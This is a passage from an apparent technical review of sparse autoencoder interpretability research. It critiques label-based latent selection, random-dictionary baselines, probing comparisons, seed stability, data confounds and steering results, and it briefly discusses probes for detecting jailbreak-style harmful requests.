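For a latent that adds nothing, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with $W_j$ below $-\tau$ therefore estimates how many false ones lie above $\tau$. The method picks the smallest $\tau$ that keeps the estimated share of false latents among those above $\tau$ under a target.

Enkhbayar kept 129 of 512 latents from an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 movie-review sentences labelled by sentiment and a target of 10%. He concludes that about 25% of highly active latents carry information about the task and that the other 75% are noise or spurious. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a latent can also be rejected for duplicating another or because there are too few data to detect a weak effect. He also reads strongly negative scores as a sign of misleading latents, although some negative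 scores would occur by chance and the method uses them to set the threshold.

The guarantee should be read with caution, because Enkhbayar generates the knockoffs as if the latents followed a normal distribution, and SAE latents are mostly zero. To estimate the correlations, he first cut the dictionary from 32,768 latents to the 512 with the highest average activation. This step uses no labels, which is a strength, but it removes over 98% of the dictionary, including any rare latent that responds to sentiment. The study covers one layer and one seed, and its classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on training data. It shows that knockoffs can be used with SAE latents, but it is weak evidence about how many latents are real.

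### What a corrected test leaves open

Activation scores remain a weak guide to steering even after correcting for multiple comparisons. Guo and colleagues select latents for each task with Benjamini–Hochberg, and they prove that, in general, no statistic computed only from natural activations and outputs can determine the effect of an edit. Natural prompts move activations only in some directions, so two models could agree on every natural prompt yet respond differently to an edit in another direction. When they set single latents to zero, a linear probe predicted the sign of the effect correctly in only 17 to 35% of cases, compared with 91 to 97% for a prediction from the model's gradients. The probe probably scored below 50% partly because it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that fires elsewhere. More labels or a stricter correction would not solve this,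 because the labels don't contain the missing information.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar limit on corrections. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis, uncorrected for multiple tests, found regions that appeared to respond to emotion. The paper repeats the experiment with 300 film-review sentences and a BERT language model with random weights. Uncorrected tests find "sentiment" components at several layers, and a correction should remove them.

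Other false findings remain after a correction. A random network passes on information about the words in its input, so a probe or a latent can be associated with sentiment well beyond chance even though the network has learned nothing. The association is real, and a test against chance is right to report it. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised version of the network and comparing the results to find out whether training contributed to the association. For probing, this comparison removes some findings and makes others considerably smaller. Such checks are not yet routine, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field's open problems, lists tests for screening thousands of neurons among the tools statisticians could develop.

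## Whether the dictionary or the search earns the score

A good score after a labelled search doesn't show how much of it comes from the trained dictionary and how much from the search. Write $S(D, L)$ for the test score after someone searches dictionary $D$ with labels $L$, and $S(\text{probe}, L)$ for the score of a probe trained on the raw activations with the same labels. Two differences help to divide the credit:

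$$\text{gain from training the dictionary} = S(D_{\text{trained}}, L) - S(D_{\text{random}}, L),$$

$$\text{gain from using a dictionary at all} = S(D_{\text{trained}}, L) - S(\text{probe}, L).$$

Comparing a trained dictionary with a random one shows how much the training helps. To measure the gain from using a dictionary at all, a study also needs a baseline that has the same number of labels but no dictionary, because a trained dictionary may be much better than a random one and still be worse than none.

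### Searching a dictionary with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built three kinds of partly random SAE:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent's direction keeps its random starting value, and training fits only the encoder.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights fix what each latent responds to. Training fits the firing threshold and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, everything trains, but a decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. If a training step takes it further away, the procedure moves it back.

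The language model keeps its trained weights, unlike the randomised BERT in the dead-salmon experiment, so a lower score must come from the dictionary.

The main comparison uses layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text for every SAE. The scores below are for SAEs with an L0 of 160 that use BatchTopK, a design that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. Each score is an average over three random seeds, except the interpretability score, which comes from a single run.

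| SAE | Variance explained | Interpretability | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | – | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 200 random latents, based on the texts that activated that latent most. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the latent. The interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions. The probing and editing tests come from SAEBench.

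Korznikov and colleagues summarise their result by saying that random baselines match trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder. They don't say which variant scored 0.87, and the closest figure in their detailed results is the soft-frozen decoder's 0.88. No single variant matches the trained SAE on all three tests. The frozen decoder scores far lower on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scores lower on probing, especially with five latents. Reporting the best of three baselines for each test, after seeing the scores, is a kind of selection that here favours the baselines.

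Saying that frozen SAEs "match" trained ones is also too strong statistically. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with frozen ones 30 times on each test, covering two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 on one-latent probing and 20 on editing, even though each comparison used only three seeds per side.

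The gaps are still much smaller than one would expect if learned features were responsible for the scores. For probing, the frozen encoder gives the cleanest estimate of what a search can do alone, because the test uses only a latent's activations, which are determined here by random weights apart from a threshold. Guessing scores 0.5, so the frozen encoder's 0.638 is 62% of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's 0.721. Across both designs and all three layers, the same calculation gives between 61% and 80%. In one-latent probing, a search through random projections can therefore produce well over half of the gain over guessing that appears to come from the dictionary.

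Korznikov and colleagues say that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance. SAEBench scores probes on held-out texts, so a frozen latent that scores well there does carry information about the concept, whereas the best of 16,384 useless latents would lose its advantage on new examples. Chance determines only which latent carries the information. The language model's activations for texts about different things already lie in different places, so a random direction will sometimes separate them.

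### A floor under the editing score

The editing scores come from RAVEL, which includes edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan. Each score averages two rates, how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing never changes the intended fact and always leaves the others alone, so it should score about 0.5.

One failed training run, a frozen-decoder SAE on Llama-3-8B, explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. On that model and on layer 19 of Gemma, trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53, so the editing test can hardly distinguish a good dictionary from a useless one. At layer 12 the gap between trained SAEs and the floor, the score for doing nothing, is wider, and the frozen decoder's 0.554 looks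 close to that floor. Only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE while scoring above the floor by a useful margin.

Editing also uses labels more heavily than probing does. It trains a mask that decides, for every latent, whether to copy its value from another city. This fits many more choices to the labels than picking one latent does, so part of a high score presumably comes from the mask.

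### How random a soft-frozen dictionary is

The strongest baseline for editing also has the most freedom. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, a random start is almost perpendicular to any particular feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Turning the latent 37 degrees towards the feature raises that cosine to about 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$.

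Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. So no latent can be expected to point straight along the feature, but many could still point partly towards it.

Their experiment with tighter limits answers this better. Each latent had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, so it could turn only 18 degrees and reach a cosine of about 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. Variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but one-latent probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. Most of the score therefore remained even though the decoder could barely move.

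A more serious concern is that both decoder baselines train the encoder freely, so it can learn which texts should activate each latent even though the latent's output direction is random. These baselines therefore test only whether learned directions matter, and those directions seem to matter little for probing. The frozen-encoder baseline tests whether learned activation patterns matter, and its larger gap on probing suggests that they do.

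A random dictionary may also score close to a trained SAE because the trained SAE learned little. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the correct width and sparsity. With realistic differences in how often features occurred, four designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and Top-k recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. SAEs trained on real activations may do as badly, which would make them easy for a random dictionary to match, or they may do better in ways the standard tests don't measure. The experiments on real activations can't show which explanation is right, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests rather than a final judgment of SAEs.

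Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, find the same insensitivity by training SAEs on less data instead of freezing them. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. One-latent probing scores hardly changed, and the SAEs trained on less data sometimes scored higher. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, however, only 2% of the latents trained on 5 million tokens had a close counterpart in the 500-million-token version, compared with 29% at 50 million. So a labelled search could find a comparably good detector in two dictionaries that had almost no latents in common.

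### Giving the same labels to a probe

Sparse probing began with neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained classifiers that could use only $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, they identified individual neurons that respond to a single concept. The procedure is the same with SAEs, except that the labels are used to rank latents instead of neurons. A high score at small $k$ shows that a few units hold the information, but finding out whether using those units helps requires a comparison with a probe that uses all the activations.

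Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some were easy, such as whether a text contains a certain phrase, and some were hard, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they ran Gemma-2-9B on the texts and recorded the last token's activations at layer 20. To build an SAE probe, they ranked latents by the absolute difference in mean activation between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on those. Five baselines used the same labelled examples and the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

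Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to lose when clean data were plentiful. They therefore looked for conditions in which a small set of meaningful latents might protect a probe from overfitting:

- For scarce data, they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024.
- For imbalance, the positive class made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples.
- For noisy labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels and tested on correct ones.
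- For shifted data, they trained on one kind of text and tested on another, for instance a translation, in eight of the tasks.

They call their measure the "quiver of arrows". Let $P$ be the set of baseline methods and $P'$ the same set with SAE probes added. From each set, a practitioner picks the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, $p^*(P)$ or $p^*(P')$, and uses it on the test data. The value of having SAE probes is

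$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(P')\big) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(P)\big).$$

Adding SAE probes to the available methods can lower the test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test. A practitioner who chooses by validation score would switch to the SAE probe and lose 0.02 on the test data. If a researcher instead reported whichever method did best on the test data, adding methods could never lower the result, and across 113 tasks the added methods would have many wins by chance.

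With ample, balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. With scarce or imbalanced data, SAE probes were selected for up to 40 tasks, but average performance did not improve in any setting. Because corrupted validation data would be a poor guide when labels are noisy, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression there, and the SAE probe did no better at any noise level. Logistic regression also generalised better on most of the shifted data.

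Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the design is slightly unfair to SAEs, because adding several SAE probes makes it more likely that a bad one will be selected through noise in the validation scores. But when they compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline on test data, the SAE probe still did worse on average in every setting. They also disclose a small leak that favours SAEs, since they used test scores to decide which SAEs and values of $k$ to carry forward. However, they chose layer 20, where the baselines did best. None of these effects seems large enough to hide a substantial advantage for SAEs.

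The result for scarce data counts against the idea that a short list helps most when labels are few, though not decisively. The SAE probes fitted weights to 16 or 128 latents instead of using just one, and many of the 113 tasks probably have no good latent. But a user can't tell in advance which tasks those are, and with a dozen examples the validation score is a poor guide.

If dictionary quality mattered much, better SAEs should make better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, all on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probe performance rose slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

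### Advantages that disappeared against stronger baselines

The two lead researchers, who sign a post about the project as Subhash and Josh, say that promising early results for SAEs repeatedly misled them. On very noisy datasets, SAE probes seemed to do better as long as the researchers took the maximum over test scores. When they had to choose a method on validation data instead, they could no longer reliably tell when the SAE probe was better.

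Their largest apparent gain came from reading the whole text instead of the last token. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's maximum over all tokens. Its baseline also took the maximum of each raw activation coordinate, which works badly because single coordinates have no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote a better baseline that learns where to look. With $x_t$ for the activation vector at token $t$ and two learned directions $q$ and $v$, it scores a text as

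$$\sum_t \text{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v).$$

The direction $q$ decides how much each token counts, and $v$ measures the concept at that token. On a random sample of the tasks, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. The win rate rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could read every token and the baselines still read one, then fell to 8.7% when both could read every token. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from the extra tokens. These percentages come from small counts, so some of the remaining 8.7% could be luck.

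One SAE result is harder to dismiss. CoLA contains sentences that linguists have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000, the combined vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a 128-latent SAE probe, which agreed with it considerably more often than logistic regression. A single latent can hardly be fitted to wrong labels, so this is the benefit one would predict from taking only a few bits from the labels. But all three methods had about the same accuracy over the whole test set. If the latent did better on the disputed sentences, it must have done worse on the others, and someone with only the original labels wouldn't know which sentences to trust it on.

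### Detecting harmful requests under new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar negative result in March 2025 on a single task they cared about, detecting harmful user requests. These included requests with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past the model's refusals. The team trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different datasets with different jailbreaks. The test prompts also included harmless ones that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

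A linear probe at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single latent could not fit the training prompts. Around 20 latents could, and they did well on fresh prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had expected a few meaningful latents to transfer better than a dense probe. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

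They also tested the dictionary separately from the search by training a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activation $x$. This involves no choice of latents, so any loss comes from the dictionary. The probe lost only 0.0018 on prompts like the training ones, but it lost 0.048 on the new prompts, or 0.039 with an SAE trained further on chat data. The SAE had discarded information that matters mainly on the new prompts, and a better search over latents can't recover it.

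The probe was already almost perfect, so the test could show SAEs doing worse or equally well, but not better. It still weakens the defence that a labelled benchmark measures only its own definition of a concept, because a probe that had merely learned the quirks of its training sets should have done worse on other datasets with other jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had first used SAE latents to help remove some formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts, which probably helped the probe to transfer. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, but kept SAEs as a tool.

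### Using every latent

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (EMNLP 2025), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They used public SAEs for three Gemma 2 models on safety-related tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic text in several languages. They summed each latent's activations over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the entire dictionary. They compared this classifier with one trained on the latents with the largest mean differences and another trained on the last token's raw activations. They report macro F1 scores (F1 averaged over the classes) above 0.8 for SAE features, higher than for the raw activations. They also report that in multilingual toxicity detection, SAE features beat every alternative when the training and test texts were in the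 same language.

The preferred method has no selection step, so its results can't show that labels merely locate a latent. It uses labels to set a weight for each of 16,000 to 131,000 latents, which is ordinary supervised training on transformed inputs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's failure-prediction study also found that the whole dictionary can do better than a selected part.

The comparison with raw activations has the same weakness as the early multi-token results, because the SAE features summarise the whole text while the raw-activation probe uses only one token. Kantamneni and colleagues point this out, and they found that converting latents to zeros and ones didn't help significantly in their own setup. A fair test would give the raw activations a learned pooling method too. It would also run a frozen-encoder dictionary through the same steps, because summing thousands of thresholded random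 projections might also produce useful features. Gallifant and colleagues did neither, so their result shows that SAE features can make a good classifier, but not that the trained dictionary is the reason.

### Whether the chosen latent returns with another seed

On the lookup view, a dictionary records features that exist in the model. If that is right, a second SAE trained on the same data should learn much the same latents, including the one the search selected. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested the general claim in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

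The latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared between two seeds. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared, which is the figure Chanin cites. Even across nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

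Stability between training runs depends heavily on the SAE's design. SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty were more stable than Top-k ones, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared between runs. Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents, or more active ones per token, reduced it. Large Top-k dictionaries offer a search the most candidates, but those candidates are therefore the least likely to reappear in another run.

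Some unshared latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, but the latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. An interpretation that seems sensible is therefore weak evidence that a latent would appear again in another SAE.

A latent chosen using labels may be more stable across seeds than average. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more seeds had better descriptions on average, and a latent that matches a human concept probably has a good description. They didn't use labels to select latents, so their percentages don't measure how often, say, a refusal latent would reappear after retraining. To measure that, a researcher would repeat the search in several retrained dictionaries and compare the selected latents' directions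 and the texts on which they fire.

In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the one-latent probing score of a trained BatchTopK SAE varied by only about 0.03 between seeds. If those dictionaries overlap as little as the ones Paulo and Belrose studied, many searches must be returning different latents with similar scores, which comparing the scores alone would not reveal. A stable score would then reflect the search and the model's activations, and would be weak evidence about any one latent.

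More data won't necessarily fix this. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on growing amounts of data converge to the same latents if, among other conditions, a single best dictionary exists and training finds it. Neither condition is certain in practice, and Locatello and colleagues' proof for disentanglement shows how the first can fail. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a milder interpretation from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable latents carry little predictive signal and tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur between seeds. In that case, retraining divides the same region of activation space differently, and a group of latents may be reproducible even if the individual latents are not.

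A difference-in-means direction has no random seed, so the same labelled examples always give the same direction. A new sample of examples can change both that direction and the choice of latent, but the latent also depends on the dictionary's training run. Users of public dictionaries usually can't check how much. Paulo and Belrose, who asked the DeepMind team, report that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Finding similar latents at neighbouring layers of that collection therefore doesn't show that they would reappear after retraining with a different seed.

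## Whether the selected latent tracks the concept or a cue in the data

A latent can track a cue in the data instead of the concept, even if it scores well on fresh examples and passes a correction for multiple tests. A search ranks latents by how well they separate the two halves of a contrast set, and the halves usually differ in more than the concept. In Joad and colleagues' contrast set, for example, the refused prompts are also the harmful ones, so a latent for harmful content could separate the halves just as well as a latent for refusal.

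Suppose a researcher wants a latent for backtracking, where a model notices a mistake and tries another way. The word "wait" appears in 90% of the backtracking examples and 5% of the others. A latent that fires exactly when the word appears has an AUROC of 0.925. A latent that responds to backtracking itself, firing on 80% of the backtracking examples and 2% of the others, has an AUROC of only 0.89, so the researcher selects the "wait" latent. Held-out examples from the same collection contain "wait" at the same rates, so the "wait" latent scores higher on them too. Fresh data can expose a latent that scored highest by chance, but here more labels from the same collection only make it more certain that the "wait" latent will be selected.

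### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues looked for this problem in latents that researchers would normally call reasoning features. Their positive texts came from either s1K, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with detailed reasoning, or General Inquiry, a set of 6,000 questions on many subjects with reasoning. Their negative texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens, ranked the dictionary's latents by Cohen's $d$ and kept the top 100. They tested ten combinations of model and layer on each of the two reasoning sets and did two reruns with other ranking scores, for a total of 22 configurations.

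For each latent, they find the tokens with the highest average activation on reasoning text and insert a few of them into Pile texts. They do this in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting short phrases. Cohen's $d$ between 500 altered and 500 unaltered texts then measures the rise in activation. An effect of at least 0.8 counts as large, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and 0.2 to 0.5 as small. Anything lower, or not statistically significant, makes the latent "context-dependent". Each latent is classed by its strongest effect across the eight methods. These are the counts for one layer of each model, with latents selected on s1K:

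| Model | Large | Medium | Small | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma-2-9B (78 latents) | 6 | 7 | 23 | 42 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

In the 14 main configurations, which cover the first three models, between 45% and 90% of candidates showed at least a small effect. Including the other eight configurations widens the range to 43–96%. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) reran the whole pipeline and got counts of 46, 12, 21 and 21, almost the same as those for the DeepSeek model.

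Ma and colleagues overstate the weakest results when they describe all these latents as activating after the insertion, because a small effect can mean that average activation rose by only a fifth of a standard deviation. If only medium and large effects are counted, the share is 29–75% in the main configurations and 8–20% in the two Gemma 2 models.

Taking the strongest of eight effects also raises the figures, though chance explains little of this. With 500 texts on each side, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so an unaffected latent would reach 0.2 less than 1% of the time even with eight tries. But the maximum shows only that at least one way of inserting the tokens works, and the typical effect may be smaller. The comparison with unaltered text also doesn't show how much of the effect any unusual tokens would produce.

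The contrast set was easy to separate from the reasoning text by surface features, because mathematical reasoning differs from web pages in subject, format and tone. Comparing reasoned and direct answers to the same questions would probably have produced fewer latents that track such cues. The choice of reasoning set also affected which latents were selected. On the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 latents from s1K and the top 100 from General Inquiry had only 11 to 32 in common. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, but a latent for reasoning in general should be on both lists.

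### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to test up to 20 context-dependent latents per configuration. They gave it each latent's top tokens and some texts that activate the latent, then had it propose what the latent detects and write two kinds of counterexample. A false positive is a text without reasoning on which the latent's activation exceeds half its maximum on reasoning text. A false negative is a paraphrase of strongly activating reasoning on which the activation stays below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each before classifying the latent. In the main configurations, it classified none of the 248 latents it examined as a genuine reasoning feature.

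One latent in Gemma-3-4B fired on a first-person account of working out how many stickers Jane has left. It also fired on a description of someone stocking a break room with coffee that used the same words "effectively", "first" and "thoroughly". It did not fire on a paraphrase of the sticker problem that kept the subtraction but dropped the first-person narration. This is good evidence that the latent responds to a style of writing.

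Other paraphrases are less convincing. For the same latent, Gemini rewrote a passage in which a model considers how to answer a question about AI research as a statement that generative AI is advancing rapidly. This removed the deliberation as well as the original wording, so a genuine reasoning latent should also have stopped firing. The protocol checks only the latent's activation, not whether Gemini kept the reasoning.

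The definition is also strict, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. A reasoning feature has to respond to reasoning, ignore text that only sounds like it, and respond the same way to any paraphrase that keeps the logic. Few detectors of anything would pass a search for three errors of each kind, and finding those errors does not show how often they occur. Ma and colleagues do not report running the procedure on a probe, or on a latent whose meaning nobody disputes. The result of zero out of 248 may therefore be partly due to a test that almost nothing can pass.

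### Why sparsity can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect cue latents from sparse methods. They write the activation on a piece of reasoning as

$$h = a v_1 + b g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that is always present, such as "wait". The random vector $g$ spreads over $k-1$ other directions and represents the many ways to word or arrange the same reasoning. The dictionary is perfect, with one latent per direction. The sparsity penalty shrinks every latent's activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue produces a single large activation, which loses little. The total size of $g$ is fixed, so its activations get smaller as $k$ grows, until almost all of them fall below $\lambda/2$ and are set to zero.

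With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue keeps an activation of 0.9. The varied part keeps about 59% of its squared size if it covers 10 directions, 15% if it covers 100, and less than 0.2% if it covers 1,000. Ma and colleagues prove that the loss is exponential in the number of directions, and prove a similar result for Top-k autoencoders.

The argument assumes that the different wordings share no direction apart from the cue. If a language model represents backtracking itself, all backtracking texts also share that direction, and an SAE can represent it as easily as it represents "wait". The theorem can't show whether such a direction exists.

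There is some evidence that one does. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on activations averaged over spans of 32 to 512 tokens. After they removed the cue words from the test texts, one of these SAEs still detected backtracking with a recall of 66%, compared with under 5% for two SAEs trained on single tokens. The low scores fit Ma and colleagues' criticism. But all the SAEs had the same limit of 128 active latents on average, so sparsity alone can't be the explanation. (Recall ignores false alarms, so 66% doesn't make it a good detector.)

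### What steering adds

Ma and colleagues ran a small steering test on Gemma-3-12B, amplifying each of the top three latents at one strength. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 26.7% without steering and 26.7%, 20.0% and 10.0% with the three latents. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. Their abstract describes these changes as minimal, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Steering probably damaged the output in general, so the test gives little information about whether the latents represent reasoning.

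Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, had obtained much better results by steering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They compiled ten words that signal reasoning, scored latents by their activity around those words, and kept 46 of the top 200 after reading what each one responds to. This is a selection of their steering results, with accuracy from a majority vote over four answers:

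| Latent amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens of reasoning on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14,000 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

The MATH-500 column has test leakage, because Galichin and colleagues tried all 46 latents on that benchmark and kept the nine that helped most, plus latent 3942, which shortens the reasoning. The other two columns don't have this problem. Six of the ten latents improved all three benchmarks, which is encouraging, but if the unsteered run scored low by chance, all six would look better at once. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain, from the best of the ten latents, is four more correct answers.

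Ma and colleagues accept that such steering can work but dispute what it shows. Amplifying a "wait" latent makes the model write "wait" more often, and a reasoning model tends to check its work after that word, so the latent could improve answers even if it represents only the word. Steering latent 61104 produced the largest gain on AIME with slightly shorter reasoning than the unsteered model's, so longer reasoning can't explain that gain, but four problems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

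A comparison between models gives Galichin and colleagues a stronger argument. They looked for latents with similar directions in SAEs adapted to the original Llama model and to the version trained to reason. On reasoning text, 4% of the 46 latents were present with the original model, compared with 51% or 60% with the reasoning model, depending on the order of training. Both models processed similar text containing the same words, so latents that only detect words should have appeared with both. The result isn't conclusive, because training a model to reason could rotate the direction for "wait", and SAE latents often fail to reappear anyway. Ma and colleagues tested the same SAE but picked latents by Cohen's $d$, so their 100 candidates need not include any of these 46.

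Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, agree that contrast pairs rarely isolate a single reasoning strategy. They keep latents whose directions promote a strategy's keywords, then choose the one that most often produces the strategy on 50 validation examples, with GPT-4o as judge. On AIME problems, across two models and five strategies, steering with the chosen latent succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 62% for a vector computed from contrast pairs and 41% for directly raising the probability of the keywords. The latents therefore do more than promote the listed keywords. But Fang and colleagues edit the model's last layer, where a change can affect later reasoning only through the words the model writes, so the latents may simply promote a better set of words.

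*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats the steering results and the insertion tests as compatible, and I think that's right. Someone can use a "wait" latent to get better answers without needing to know what it represents, but a latent that fires on text about stocking a break room is unreliable for monitoring a model's reasoning.

### Rewards that partly tracked finished answers

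*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* labels texts by reward score, which looks safer than using a list of words because the score depends on how well the reasoning worked. A language model wrote the texts during reinforcement learning, and each has a reward between −1 and 3. The paper counts texts with a reward of at least 2 as good reasoning and those with 0.5 or less as bad, and trains an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 of each. It calls this "label-free", although it uses the reward as a label twice, first to choose the training texts and then to choose the latents.

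The paper measures separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two classes form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 latents. It rose to 0.79 when only the latents that individually separate the classes were kept and projected onto two dimensions. The paper in effect acknowledges that test leakage produces this jump.

Three controls change how to read the 0.79:

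- A classifier that sees only word statistics, with no access to activations, reached an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts.
- A classifier given only the text's length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether the text contained a boxed final answer reached 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good texts and 69% of the bad ones.
- A public SAE trained on ordinary text had no latent that passed the selection threshold. Its 50 most different latents, projected in the same way, gave a silhouette of 0.02.

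The paper concludes that the separation mostly reflects whether the solution was complete, and that the 0.79 comes from fitting the SAE to these particular texts. The first conclusion is less well supported than the second. The word classifier still scored 0.83 after digits and answer-format words were removed, so other vocabulary must also separate the classes, and the 0.70 varied by 0.20 across the cross-validation runs. The public SAE is also an imperfect control, because it was trained without this kind of text as well as without the reward-based selection. An SAE trained on unselected reasoning would isolate the effect of the reward, but the paper leaves that to future work.

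### Building a better contrast set

About 690 of the 1,000 low-reward texts contain a boxed answer, so a researcher could repeat the search using only finished solutions, which is a simple form of matching. A closer match would pair a good and a bad solution to the same problem, with similar length and format, and rank latents by the difference within each pair. Subject and difficulty would then be the same for both solutions.

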